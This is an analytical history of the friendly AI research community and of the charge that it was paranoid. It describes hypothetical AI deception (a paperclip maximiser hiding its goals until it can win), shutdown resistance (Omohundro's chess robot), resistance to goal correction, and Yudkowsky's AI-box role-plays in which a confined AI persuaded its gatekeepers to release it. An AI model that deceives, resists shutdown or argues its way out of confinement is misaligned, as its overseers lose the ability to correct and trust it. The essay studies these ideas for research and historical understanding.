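# The "friendly AI" research community of the 2000s and 2010s: its aims, its institutions and the charge that it is paranoid

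## What friendly AI was, and what the charge of paranoia says

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, coined the term "friendly AI" for a machine far more intelligent than people, with goals that are, and remain, good for humanity. From 2000, a small community worked on how to design such a machine. It began around Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American nonprofit, and from 2005 it had a second centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its members thought that somebody might well build a machine that intelligent, and that it could kill everyone if its goals were badly chosen. Most outsiders ignored them or thought the worry premature, and some called it a religion or a kind of paranoia.

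### The vocabulary

"Friendly" is a technical term here. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky separated the question of whether people can create a mind that equals or surpasses the human mind from the question of whether doing so would make the world better. He used "Friendly", with a capital F, for an AI designed to be and remain benevolent. The requirement that it remain benevolent matters because the community had in mind a machine that can rewrite its own program, and a rewrite might change its goals.

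Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. The intelligence explosion is the idea that an AGI able to improve AI design would become a superintelligence by improving itself repeatedly, with each improvement enabling the next. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

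The community usually described a machine's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. An idealised agent with utility function U picks the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all possible outcomes o. Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a.

Suppose that U counts only paperclips. Compare a world that has a billion paperclips and all of its people with a world that has a billion and one paperclips and no people. U ranks the second world higher, by one, because people count neither for nor against a world. A summary of the argument on the economics site Econlib (2016) treats the matter as an opportunity cost, since the atoms in human bodies could be made into paperclips instead. According to the summary, a machine with this goal would also try to improve itself, gain control of resources and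 persuade its programmers that it was friendly, hiding its real goals until it was nearly certain to succeed.

An obvious objection is that a machine clever enough to do all this would know that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, includes this objection in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such arguments, and answers that a system can be a very powerful optimiser without sharing human goals. The machine may understand its makers' wishes and use that understanding only to predict what they will do. The paperclip example illustrates this possibility but does not prove it, and whether high intelligence is compatible with such a wide range of goals is one of the main questions on which the dispute depends.

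Other names have since replaced "friendly AI". The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* treats "value alignment", "AI control", "friendly AI" and "AI safety" as labels for the same work. Alignment, now the usual word, means making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. This is a weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's, since a system can do what its user intends even when that is bad for humanity.

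### Kurzweil's futurists and machine ethics

Outsiders often took the community for a branch of Ray Kurzweil's following. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that exponential progress in computing would transform human life by about 2045, and he looked forward to it. *The Singularity Wars*, an account by a supporter of Yudkowsky's institute, says that Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean accelerating change across technology, while Yudkowsky used it to mean the intelligence explosion. Someone who expects steady acceleration with good results will want to speed it up and help people adapt, whereas someone who expects a single self-improving machine, with results that depend on its goals, will want to get those goals right before anyone switches it on.

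The organisations made the confusion worse. The Bay Area had a Singularity Institute and, from 2008, a Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded and which taught new technology. The institute and Kurzweil had launched an annual Singularity Summit in 2006, where speakers talked about whatever technological subject interested them. Kurzweil also sat on the institute's board for some years, although a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had looked at the board's minutes reported that Kurzweil did not know this for most of that time. Singularity University eventually bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand, and in 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

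The separation was never complete. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the years from 2000 to 2012 as a time of close connections between the new safety organisations and transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. Critics who found this common background suspect were pointing to a real connection, but objections to Kurzweil's dates or his optimism did not address the argument about goals.

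Academic machine ethics is a related but quieter field that studies how existing machines, or machines that engineers could soon build, ought to behave, such as what a care robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. The hard part is usually finding the right answer and expressing it as a rule. Friendly AI researchers expected that it would also be hard to make a self-modifying machine far cleverer than its makers keep to any answer at all. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American scholarly society for AI, considered both subjects. Its report, which Yampolskiy quotes, treated principles for guiding semi-autonomous systems as a matter of ongoing research and recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

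People in AI safety still draw a version of this boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that they tend to define their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and to treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. The two philosophers would rather count all research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research. The narrower usage is the relevant one for the history of friendly AI, because the charge of paranoia concerned the catastrophes.

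### People and organisations

- Eliezer Yudkowsky started SIAI in 2000 with partners, coined "friendly AI" and wrote much of the community's early theory.
- SIAI, later MIRI, was the organisation most closely identified with friendly AI research.
- Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes as widely seen as the reference book on the topic.
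- FHI, Bostrom's institute, studied what *The misfit prodigy* calls "big-picture questions for humanity", AI among them, and closed in 2024 after 19 years.
- Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that goal-driven systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers took precautions.
- Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, later defended a version of the worry from inside academic computer science.
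- LessWrong, a website about rational thinking, took up much of Yudkowsky's effort from 2008 and brought in new researchers.
- The Center for Applied Rationality, which SIAI spun off in 2012, taught reasoning skills.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, announced in 2012, made future machine intelligence one of its main subjects.
- The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, the programmer Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014, gave grants and campaigned against large-scale risks from technology.

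### Where the word "paranoia" comes from

The full phrase "institutionalised paranoia" has no first user who can be named with any confidence. It is best read as a summary of a family of criticisms. The single word "paranoid" has a somewhat better trail. Yampolskiy puts it in a long list of epithets that sceptics have used, near "luddite", "technopanic" and "pseudoscientific", and a footnote traces it to a comment by the psychologist Steven Pinker on a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Edge, the online magazine that published the essay, does list Pinker among the respondents. Yampolskiy gives no sentence from the comment, however, so the footnote is thin evidence for what Pinker meant. A clearer statement of his view stands in the editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, which quotes him as saying that AI dystopias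 "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That is an objection to a premise, and one can weigh it without asking about anybody's state of mind. (The paperclip machine, for what it is worth, has no such psychology.)

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that talk of a superior artificial being brings religious thinking into a technical field, whether the speaker welcomes the machines or dreads them. Separating Yudkowsky from Kurzweil therefore does not answer his criticism. He also claimed that the myth serves an elite, by which he meant the people who run the largest computers and profit from the unpaid work of others, such as translators whose texts are used in translation software. That group hardly includes small research charities.

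The source that most closely matches the whole phrase is earlier and much weaker. In March 2014 a pseudonymous blogger, Singularity Utopia, published *AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk*, which called friendly AI researchers "extremely dangerous" and worry about AI "a paranoid fantasy". It also attacked the organisations as "backed by millionaires or staffed by lettered and aloof academics". The post shows that somebody made the accusation, but does little to support it. The blogger also expected everything to be free and all governments abolished by 2045, and held that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be safe because logic is universal.

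This report treats the charge of "paranoia" as a claim about how a group reasoned and organised itself, not as a diagnosis of anyone. The distinction matters in practice because a psychological label can end an argument that evidence should decide. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a report by fellows of a group called Project Sapience, complained of this, saying that critics of AI concerns were denying that there was a legitimate debate to have.

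### Four claims inside the charge

The charge of paranoia contains four claims: that the fear was greater than the evidence justified (disproportion), that members explained away reassuring evidence (insulation), that organisations drew income and standing from the threat (organisation), and that no available research could settle the matter (intractability). Each could be true while the others were false. For example, an organisation can draw its income from a threat that is real, as a fire brigade does.

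Whether a fear was disproportionate depends on the evidence people had at the time, not on whether the danger later proved real. The usual objection, which Yampolskiy files under "Too Far", is that superintelligence is hundreds or even thousands of years off, so working on it now is a waste of effort. He answers that safety methods may take even longer to develop than the machines. He also argues that even the tiniest probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, outweighs any scepticism. But if the stake V is infinite, then p · V is infinite for every probability p above zero, so the argument justifies the same alarm whether the probability is one in ten or one in a trillion, and for every other catastrophe with a nonzero chance of ending everything. Disproportion can only be judged by looking at p itself, how soon people expected the danger, and the reasons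 they gave.

A milder version of the claim concerns priorities and doesn't imply that anyone is paranoid. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and later an executive at Meta, thinks the current problems of AI deserve full attention and many predictions about its capabilities are speculative.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a version of the claim of insulation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for a critic to respond to. They have an interest in the dispute, since that community has criticised their company, Mechanize. The underlying worry is still serious, because if a dangerous machine would behave well until it could win, as in the paperclip story, good behaviour seems to prove nothing about whether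 a machine is safe.

Probability theory gives a fair test of whether a community is insulated from evidence. An observation should multiply the odds of "dangerous" against "safe" by the ratio of how likely it is under each hypothesis. Suppose a dangerous system would visibly misbehave in 5% of tests and a safe one in 0.1%. One instance of misbehaviour then multiplies the odds of danger by 50, and one clean test multiplies them by about 0.95. So it can be reasonable to react much more strongly to misbehaviour than to a clean test. But it is unreasonable to count misbehaviour as evidence of danger and give clean tests no weight, however many there are. A community is insulated to the extent that it does this, or that it refuses to name in advance any observation that would lower its fear.

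A research community can also insulate itself by explaining why critics disagree instead of answering them. Yampolskiy comes close to this at times. He compares sceptics with climate-change deniers, attributes their views to ignorance of the literature, bias and financial interest, and writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best work on AI risk and stay unconvinced. On that view, disagreement is a sign that the critic has not read enough. But he is not thoroughly insulated, since the same survey answers dozens of objections on their content, though often briefly, and proposes that impartial juries of scientists from outside the field evaluate the evidence.

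In its weak form, the claim about organisation is the easiest to establish, because people who work full-time on a danger lose something if it proves imaginary. Yampolskiy says in his acknowledgements that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished. He makes the same point more forcefully against AI developers, whose careers and stock options depend on the opposite conclusion. These interests are a reason to check both sides' work, but they cannot show which side is right. The stronger claim, that the organisations kept the fear alive, needs evidence about their conduct, such as whether they described the danger as greater when money was short, or whether an employee who reached a reassuring conclusion could publish it and keep the job.

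Intractability is easy to confuse with insulation, which is a fault in how people treat evidence. A problem is intractable when the evidence is out of reach, so that even the most open-minded researcher would be stuck. The claim of intractability could mean that nobody could yet find out whether superintelligence would be dangerous, or that nobody could yet make progress on keeping it safe, because there was no superintelligence to experiment on. Yampolskiy answers the second version by pointing out that the field has produced many publications, including his own. That is a poor answer, because a problem is tractable only if work done now makes progress that others can check, and the publications may not contain any such progress.

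Some of his concessions help the critics more than he seems to notice. He grants that the evidence of risk from superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence of risk from existing ones, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. He then puts the burden of proving that AI will be safe on its developers, but adds that the best anyone can hope to show is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". If developers must prove safety but cannot, no result they produce could end the worry. A defender can reply that the technology is at fault, and that a product nobody can show to be safe is worth worrying about. The reply has some force, but it does not settle what researchers without a superintelligence could usefully do. The answer may also change as systems appear on which people can test at least parts of the old predictions.

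## 1996–2004: from hastening superintelligence to making it safe

Yudkowsky, the founder of the friendly AI community, at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list announcement he wrote at 17, he presented his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" and offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a later post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he traced this goal to a library book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that history would pass beyond human understanding once minds more intelligent than people existed. Yudkowsky recalled knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

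### A race against nanotechnology

Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a plan in *The Plan to Singularity* for building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to prevent that, so it had to come before nanotechnology.

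He was therefore already afraid of extinction, but over the next few years he changed his mind about where the danger lay. The year 2010 passed without nanotechnological weapons of the kind he had feared. He had called 2010 only the probable deadline, and thought it equally possible that both technologies would advance more slowly. But based on that guess, he proposed to build a superintelligence quickly, and he trusted it to "decide what to do next" once it had improved itself enough.

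Volunteers were to write the core of the program as open-source software, as they had written the operating system Linux, and companies would build an industry on it by selling tools that help programmers. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would start with one or two full-time developers and later rely mainly on donations from Silicon Valley millionaires. Yudkowsky hoped that politicians would leave the project alone, but he advised supporters to prepare to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. He mentioned moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China.

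Yudkowsky founded SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax form gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This is weak evidence of its aim in July, because American nonprofits file this form after the year it covers. That September, Yudkowsky marked much of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete because he now thought a private team might build the seed AI without an industry around it. He did not mention any danger from the AI.

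### A small doubt in 2000

Yudkowsky's later essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* explains why he had thought a safe design unnecessary. In 1997 he believed that any superintelligence would work out what was right, better than people could, and do it. By 2000 he thought he had proved that building one was the right thing to do if anything was. He reasoned that the machine would discover what was right and act on it, unless nothing was right, in which case building it could not be wrong. He later concluded that he had been mistaken to assume that whatever is right must be able to persuade every possible mind. A machine might understand a moral argument perfectly well and have no motive to act on it.

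Yudkowsky's doubt started with the thought that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. He could easily answer that ignoring preferences is not wrong in a meaningless world. But those people would then have a reason to back a rival project, and he found the idea of a fight over superintelligence unbearably stupid. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably rather not die in either case. So he began to design a "fallback morality" in case superintelligences do not derive goals from pure logic, expecting it to be a minor fix.

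Yudkowsky (2004) gave a shorter version of the story in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, saying that he made a huge philosophical blunder at 16 and admitted the problem at 20. He turned 21 on 11 September 2000, so if both accounts are accurate, the doubt came at about the time of the founding or within weeks of it. Both are his own recollections, and he wrote the longer one as a lesson in changing one's mind, so it may be neater than the events were. He lost his confidence through reasoning, much as he had gained it, and neither account mentions an experiment or a new machine.

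### The design of 2001

In June 2001 SIAI published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which was nearly as long as a book. *Creating Friendly AI* rejected designs that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because a machine that kept improving would outgrow both. It also assumed, as a precaution, that nobody could constrain the AI by force. Yudkowsky tested a version of this assumption in March and July 2002, in two role-plays in which he played a confined AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he persuaded both "gatekeepers", Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, to let the AI out. He refused to publish the transcripts, so outsiders cannot judge the arguments he used.

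The design gives the AI a top goal, or supergoal, and the AI values every other goal only for what it contributes to that one. Yudkowsky's example was a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side causes them. An AI that directs traffic there should have "fewer accidents" as its supergoal and "drive on the right" as a subgoal. If it expects 100 accidents a year when everyone drives on the right and 150 when everyone drives on the left, it values driving on the right at 50 avoided accidents. If better data reverse the two figures, it switches to the left, and its supergoal stays the same. It also values its own survival and computing power only for what they contribute to the supergoal.

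All this depends on the supergoal being right, and programmers make mistakes. A machine that maximises a fixed utility function U resists having U replaced with something better, because it judges every proposal by U and expects less U after the replacement. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its description of the supergoal as a hypothesis, and what the programmers tell it as evidence about what the supergoal should be.

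Suppose the makers of the traffic AI meant "fewer accidents", but a badly worded instruction has left it 80% sure that they meant "shorter journeys". A programmer then objects to what it is doing. If that objection is 20 times as likely when "fewer accidents" is the true goal, the odds move from 4 to 1 for shorter journeys to 5 to 1 for fewer accidents, and the AI starts trying to reduce accidents instead. It has no reason to resist, because the objection helps it find out what its makers intended. A related rule, "causal validity semantics", required the AI to model the process that created it, so that it could recognise a goal that came from a mistake such as a typing error.

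Self-modification makes the problem harder. When the AI considers rewriting its own code, it judges the new version's predicted behavior by its present goals. That tends to preserve those goals, including any mistaken ones. The procedure for correcting goals therefore had to survive every rewrite. In 2004 Yudkowsky described the task as constructing "a correctable utility function" by a method that stays stable when the machine modifies itself.

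The weak point is that somebody has to specify what counts as evidence about the supergoal and how much an objection should change the odds. If the traffic AI gave "shorter journeys" a probability of 99.99%, the same objection would lower it only to about 99.8%. Yudkowsky nevertheless had very high hopes for the finished machine. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, and would redesign itself if somebody later found a better theory of friendliness than his.

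Yudkowsky also considered a sceptic's story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a computer, killing everyone. He replied that the story frightens people because they all recognise the AI's behaviour as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully shared their understanding might need no compromises in its design. A sceptic could accept this and still ask how anyone would give an AI that understanding.

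In a footnote relevant to the charge of paranoia, Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect AI would give its programmers no justified anxiety, but that a good programmer would keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks" even if all the evidence so far had gone against them. Engineers who guard against rare disasters talk the same way. Yudkowsky did not say there how far results showing no problems should lower the estimate of danger, so it is unclear whether this attitude would shield a belief in the danger from contrary evidence.

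### "I'm not ready"

SIAI was still trying to build the machine. In July 2001 it began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help with the work, and it cancelled the project in 2003. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a further change of mind, which one reader dated to late 2002. Yudkowsky realised that he had avoided revising his plans for six years, that he had to say "I'm not ready," and that a course of action could kill him even if he had a good argument for it.

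Yudkowsky did not give up on AI. The same reader quoted a December 2002 message in which he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and would share his ideas if somebody found at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. He thought nobody was paying enough attention to fund this, and computers were getting faster in the meantime.

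Another reader, Cormac, asked how far these gross past failures had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. Yudkowsky had been sure that superintelligence would be good before he became sure that it would be deadly by default, which shows that he can be sure and wrong. This should reduce his confidence in the danger somewhat, but it is no reason to return to the earlier belief, because the argument for it had failed.

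Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had a more practical objection. He argued that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss important things and would take longer than rivals who simply built one. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness could not be added to a finished AI, so research on it was AGI research that excluded unstable designs. Legg replied that this still left a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and that their work was unlikely to affect the future if they did not finish first. The old plan had also relied on finishing first, which the new one made much less likely. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, saw no point in finishing first with a machine that nobody knew to be good. That is true, but it does not remove the risk that somebody else will build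 such a machine first.

### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already raised the question of who would build a superintelligence in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He shared SIAI's belief that superintelligence was coming and could be dangerous, but he attacked both *Creating Friendly AI* and the shorter guidelines SIAI had drawn from it, mainly for leaving out politics.

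Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also quoted Yudkowsky's view that regulations were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard thought this naive. Researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers belonging to corporations and governments. These owners would choose the AIs' goals, which would be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. They could hire the researchers, buy their results or, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s, forbid them to publish.

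The rest of Hibbard's critique dealt with the design. Under the guidelines, the AI was to respond to "valid" or "good" changes to its goals and notice when it was "mistaken", but these words were not rigorously defined, so a company could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky's formal definition of friendliness required the AI to separate the layers of the human mind that all people share from those that vary, and to work out from this what an ideal altruist would do. Hibbard argued that only a superintelligence could do this, and that until the AI became one, its programmers would be free to choose whatever values guided its learning. He also thought that SIAI relied too heavily on probabilistic reasoning as a model of intelligence, and that an analysis of safe AI had to start from learning through experience and reward.

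Instead, he proposed a broad public movement that would push elected governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared such regulation with existing laws on dangerous products and pollution.

SIAI replied on the mailing lists and asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, which he did. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part, suggested that the two sides differed over how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Inspectors of large computers would come too late if a small team could turn a weak program into a superhuman one in days, but they would have something to inspect if the process took years and billions of dollars. Hibbard got the impression that SIAI had contempt for the democratic process and the general public, and compared SIAI with the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. This is one participant's view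 of his opponents, but it is understandable given Yudkowsky's earlier advice to evade regulation.

SIAI's best answer to Hibbard appeared in 2004, in a text that does not name him. Yudkowsky wrote that without a technical solution, the intentions of whoever builds a superintelligence are irrelevant to the outcome. A law that requires the right goals will not help if nobody knows how to give them to a machine. Yudkowsky had also lost his earlier confidence in the brightest researchers. He now worried less about terrorists than about brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, because he expected them to build a superintelligence first and kill everyone by accident. That is an argument for stopping these researchers, or at least supervising them, but he did not draw that conclusion.

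### Coherent extrapolated volition

The 2004 text was mainly about what to ask of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to find a framework in which a goal would not wipe out humanity by accident, and his proposal assumed that somebody had already done so. Without such a framework, an AI that valued presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its reward, and an AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

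Yudkowsky started from the difference between a person's decision and what he called their volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea to all of humanity. He proposed that an AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured further together. It should then act on the wishes that agree.

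The difference is larger in a second case, where Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that this is an excuse and that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and it predicts that this hope will grow stronger. The AI works out that Fred would be horrified by his plan if he had less hatred. So Fred's extrapolated volition, unlike his present decision, is that Steve should live.

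The outcome in this case depends on which part of Fred the AI treats as the flaw. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Fred decides, because the AI counts only the desires that Fred would want it to count. Fred disapproves of his own hatred, so the rule gives a reassuring answer here. If he were proud of it, extrapolating his wishes might well lead to murder, and Steve would have to be protected by everyone else's wishes.

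"Coherent" refers partly to agreement between people. Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, consistent preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula for combining the two and no way to measure strength, though the outcome depends on it. Multiplying numbers by strength, for example, would give the 10% a score of 0.09 at a strength of 0.9, and the 60% a score of 0.06 at a strength of 0.1.

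He gave three further measures:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a volition is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.

All three were to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". If people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake today, but a decent reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes. If the volitions were too chaotic to read, a young AI was to call a programmer, wait or shut itself down rather than guess.

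Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a first step, which could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want. In a message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, he explained that the collective volition would be the function that decided what the AI's code should be, rather than something outside the AI that it would try to satisfy. He also refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and did not think programmers deserved a larger vote than anyone else.

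He admitted that this modesty carried a serious risk. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility". The programmers could switch the machine off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but they could not edit the result. He would allow them perhaps three attempts with different starting points, because he thought that with more they would be choosing the future themselves.

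### Obsolete in two days

Yudkowsky declared the text out of date two days after writing it, because he had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. The rules about coherence belonged mostly in the description. If they were part of the starting procedure, they might require so much agreement that humanity could never replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He left the error in, added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005, and remarked that nothing he had tried to write in three years was still current when he published it. A commenter on his later post *what i think if not why* complained that there had been no word of progress since.

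This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a sect guarding a doctrine, but it supports the complaint that outsiders had no stable theory to examine.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the theory an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good", but he found that it discounted the politics that would come before superintelligence. He was right about the politics, because the proposal gives every person a say only if whoever builds the machine wants them to have one, and a company that preferred profit could ignore it.

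Yudkowsky regarded most argument about such matters as a dangerous amusement. In the 2004 text he announced, as an experiment, that people would have to donate to SIAI before arguing on SL4 about what kind of world the machine would create. They could pay $10 for 48 hours, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the singularity. Technical discussion and pointing out problems stayed free, but he would decide what counted as either, and he warned that anyone who disguised speculation as a possible problem would get a bill.

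## 2005–2011: the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default

By 2005 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless its makers first solved the problem of its goals. Over the next seven years he, Omohundro and Bostrom published most of the reasoning behind this belief, though in separate places. Together with an older idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, it comes to five premises:

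1. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a still better one, which can do the same again.
2. High intelligence does not by itself bring good goals.
3. Machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves and gather resources.
4. Human values have many parts, and a goal that omits one of them can ruin the future.
5. The improvement would be so fast, and so concentrated in one place, that nobody could correct a mistake.

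"By default" means that the disaster would happen unless somebody made a special effort to prevent it. The argument needs all five premises, so a critic who rejects one can reject this particular route to disaster, and doubts about several compound. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33%. At 50% each, the result is about 3%. Either figure would be a reason to worry, but not to be nearly certain of disaster.

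### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that such a machine could design better ones and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Alan Turing had already written in 1951 that he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

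Good was more hopeful than the people who later adopted his idea. His abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 1999. But Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also forecast, in a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that somebody would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century, which proved wrong.

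The premise has a gap, because a machine that can always design a better one need not cause an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires improvements that stay large and come quickly.

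The philosopher Colin Allen, in a commentary on Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a time when an AI is superhumanly intelligent but gave no clue how it gets there. Allen thought the route mattered, since the risks might be different if superhuman AI came from self-driving cars rather than military robots.

If Good's premise is false, machines might still surpass people, but human engineers would have to do most of the work and could examine each new version before building the next.

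### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom (2012) named the second premise the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any combination of intelligence level and final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, is possible in an agent. For example, there could be a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

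Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly to get what he wants. Bostrom argued that, likewise, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine might be excellent at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

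Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also limits what the thesis can show, because it is then not very surprising that the goals can vary. Bostrom said that he was describing which agents are logically possible, and that a machine might inherit human motives if its makers copied a human brain. He added that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi would "probably" be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. The danger argument depends heavily on this "probably", because it is about the machines people would actually build. Goertzel, who rejected the argument, complained in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) that its supporters often discussed a possible disaster as if they had shown it to be likely.

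The strongest denial of the orthogonality thesis is that enough intelligence always produces good goals. If that were true, the safest policy would be to make machines as intelligent as possible. Yudkowsky had believed this in 1997.

### Self-protection and resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, argues that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid being switched off and acquire resources, unless these tendencies were "explicitly counteracted".

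He explained the reasoning with a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk. A robot that is switched off wins no more games. If it expects to win 1,000 more games by staying on, and resisting the person at the plug has an even chance of success but uses up ten wins' worth of time, then resisting is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 expected wins. Complying is worth none, so the robot would prefer to resist even if it had no fear of death.

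The calculation assumes that the robot maximises a utility function. Omohundro argued that advanced systems would come to behave this way because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep moving, and if each move costs $10, every round trip leaves them $30 poorer. A machine that can examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Bostrom thought this reason was weaker than it looks, because an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. So an advanced AI might remain a collection of habits that no single utility function describes, and the calculation about the plug might not apply to it.

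Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. A robot that cared only about its current board game would gain nothing by resisting shutdown once the game was over. He and Omohundro both listed cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up much memory and will probably never matter, or adopt a real desire for revenge and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. Omohundro credited the revenge example to Carl Shulman, another researcher in the community.

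Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He preferred the term "instrumental convergence", meaning that the same intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals.

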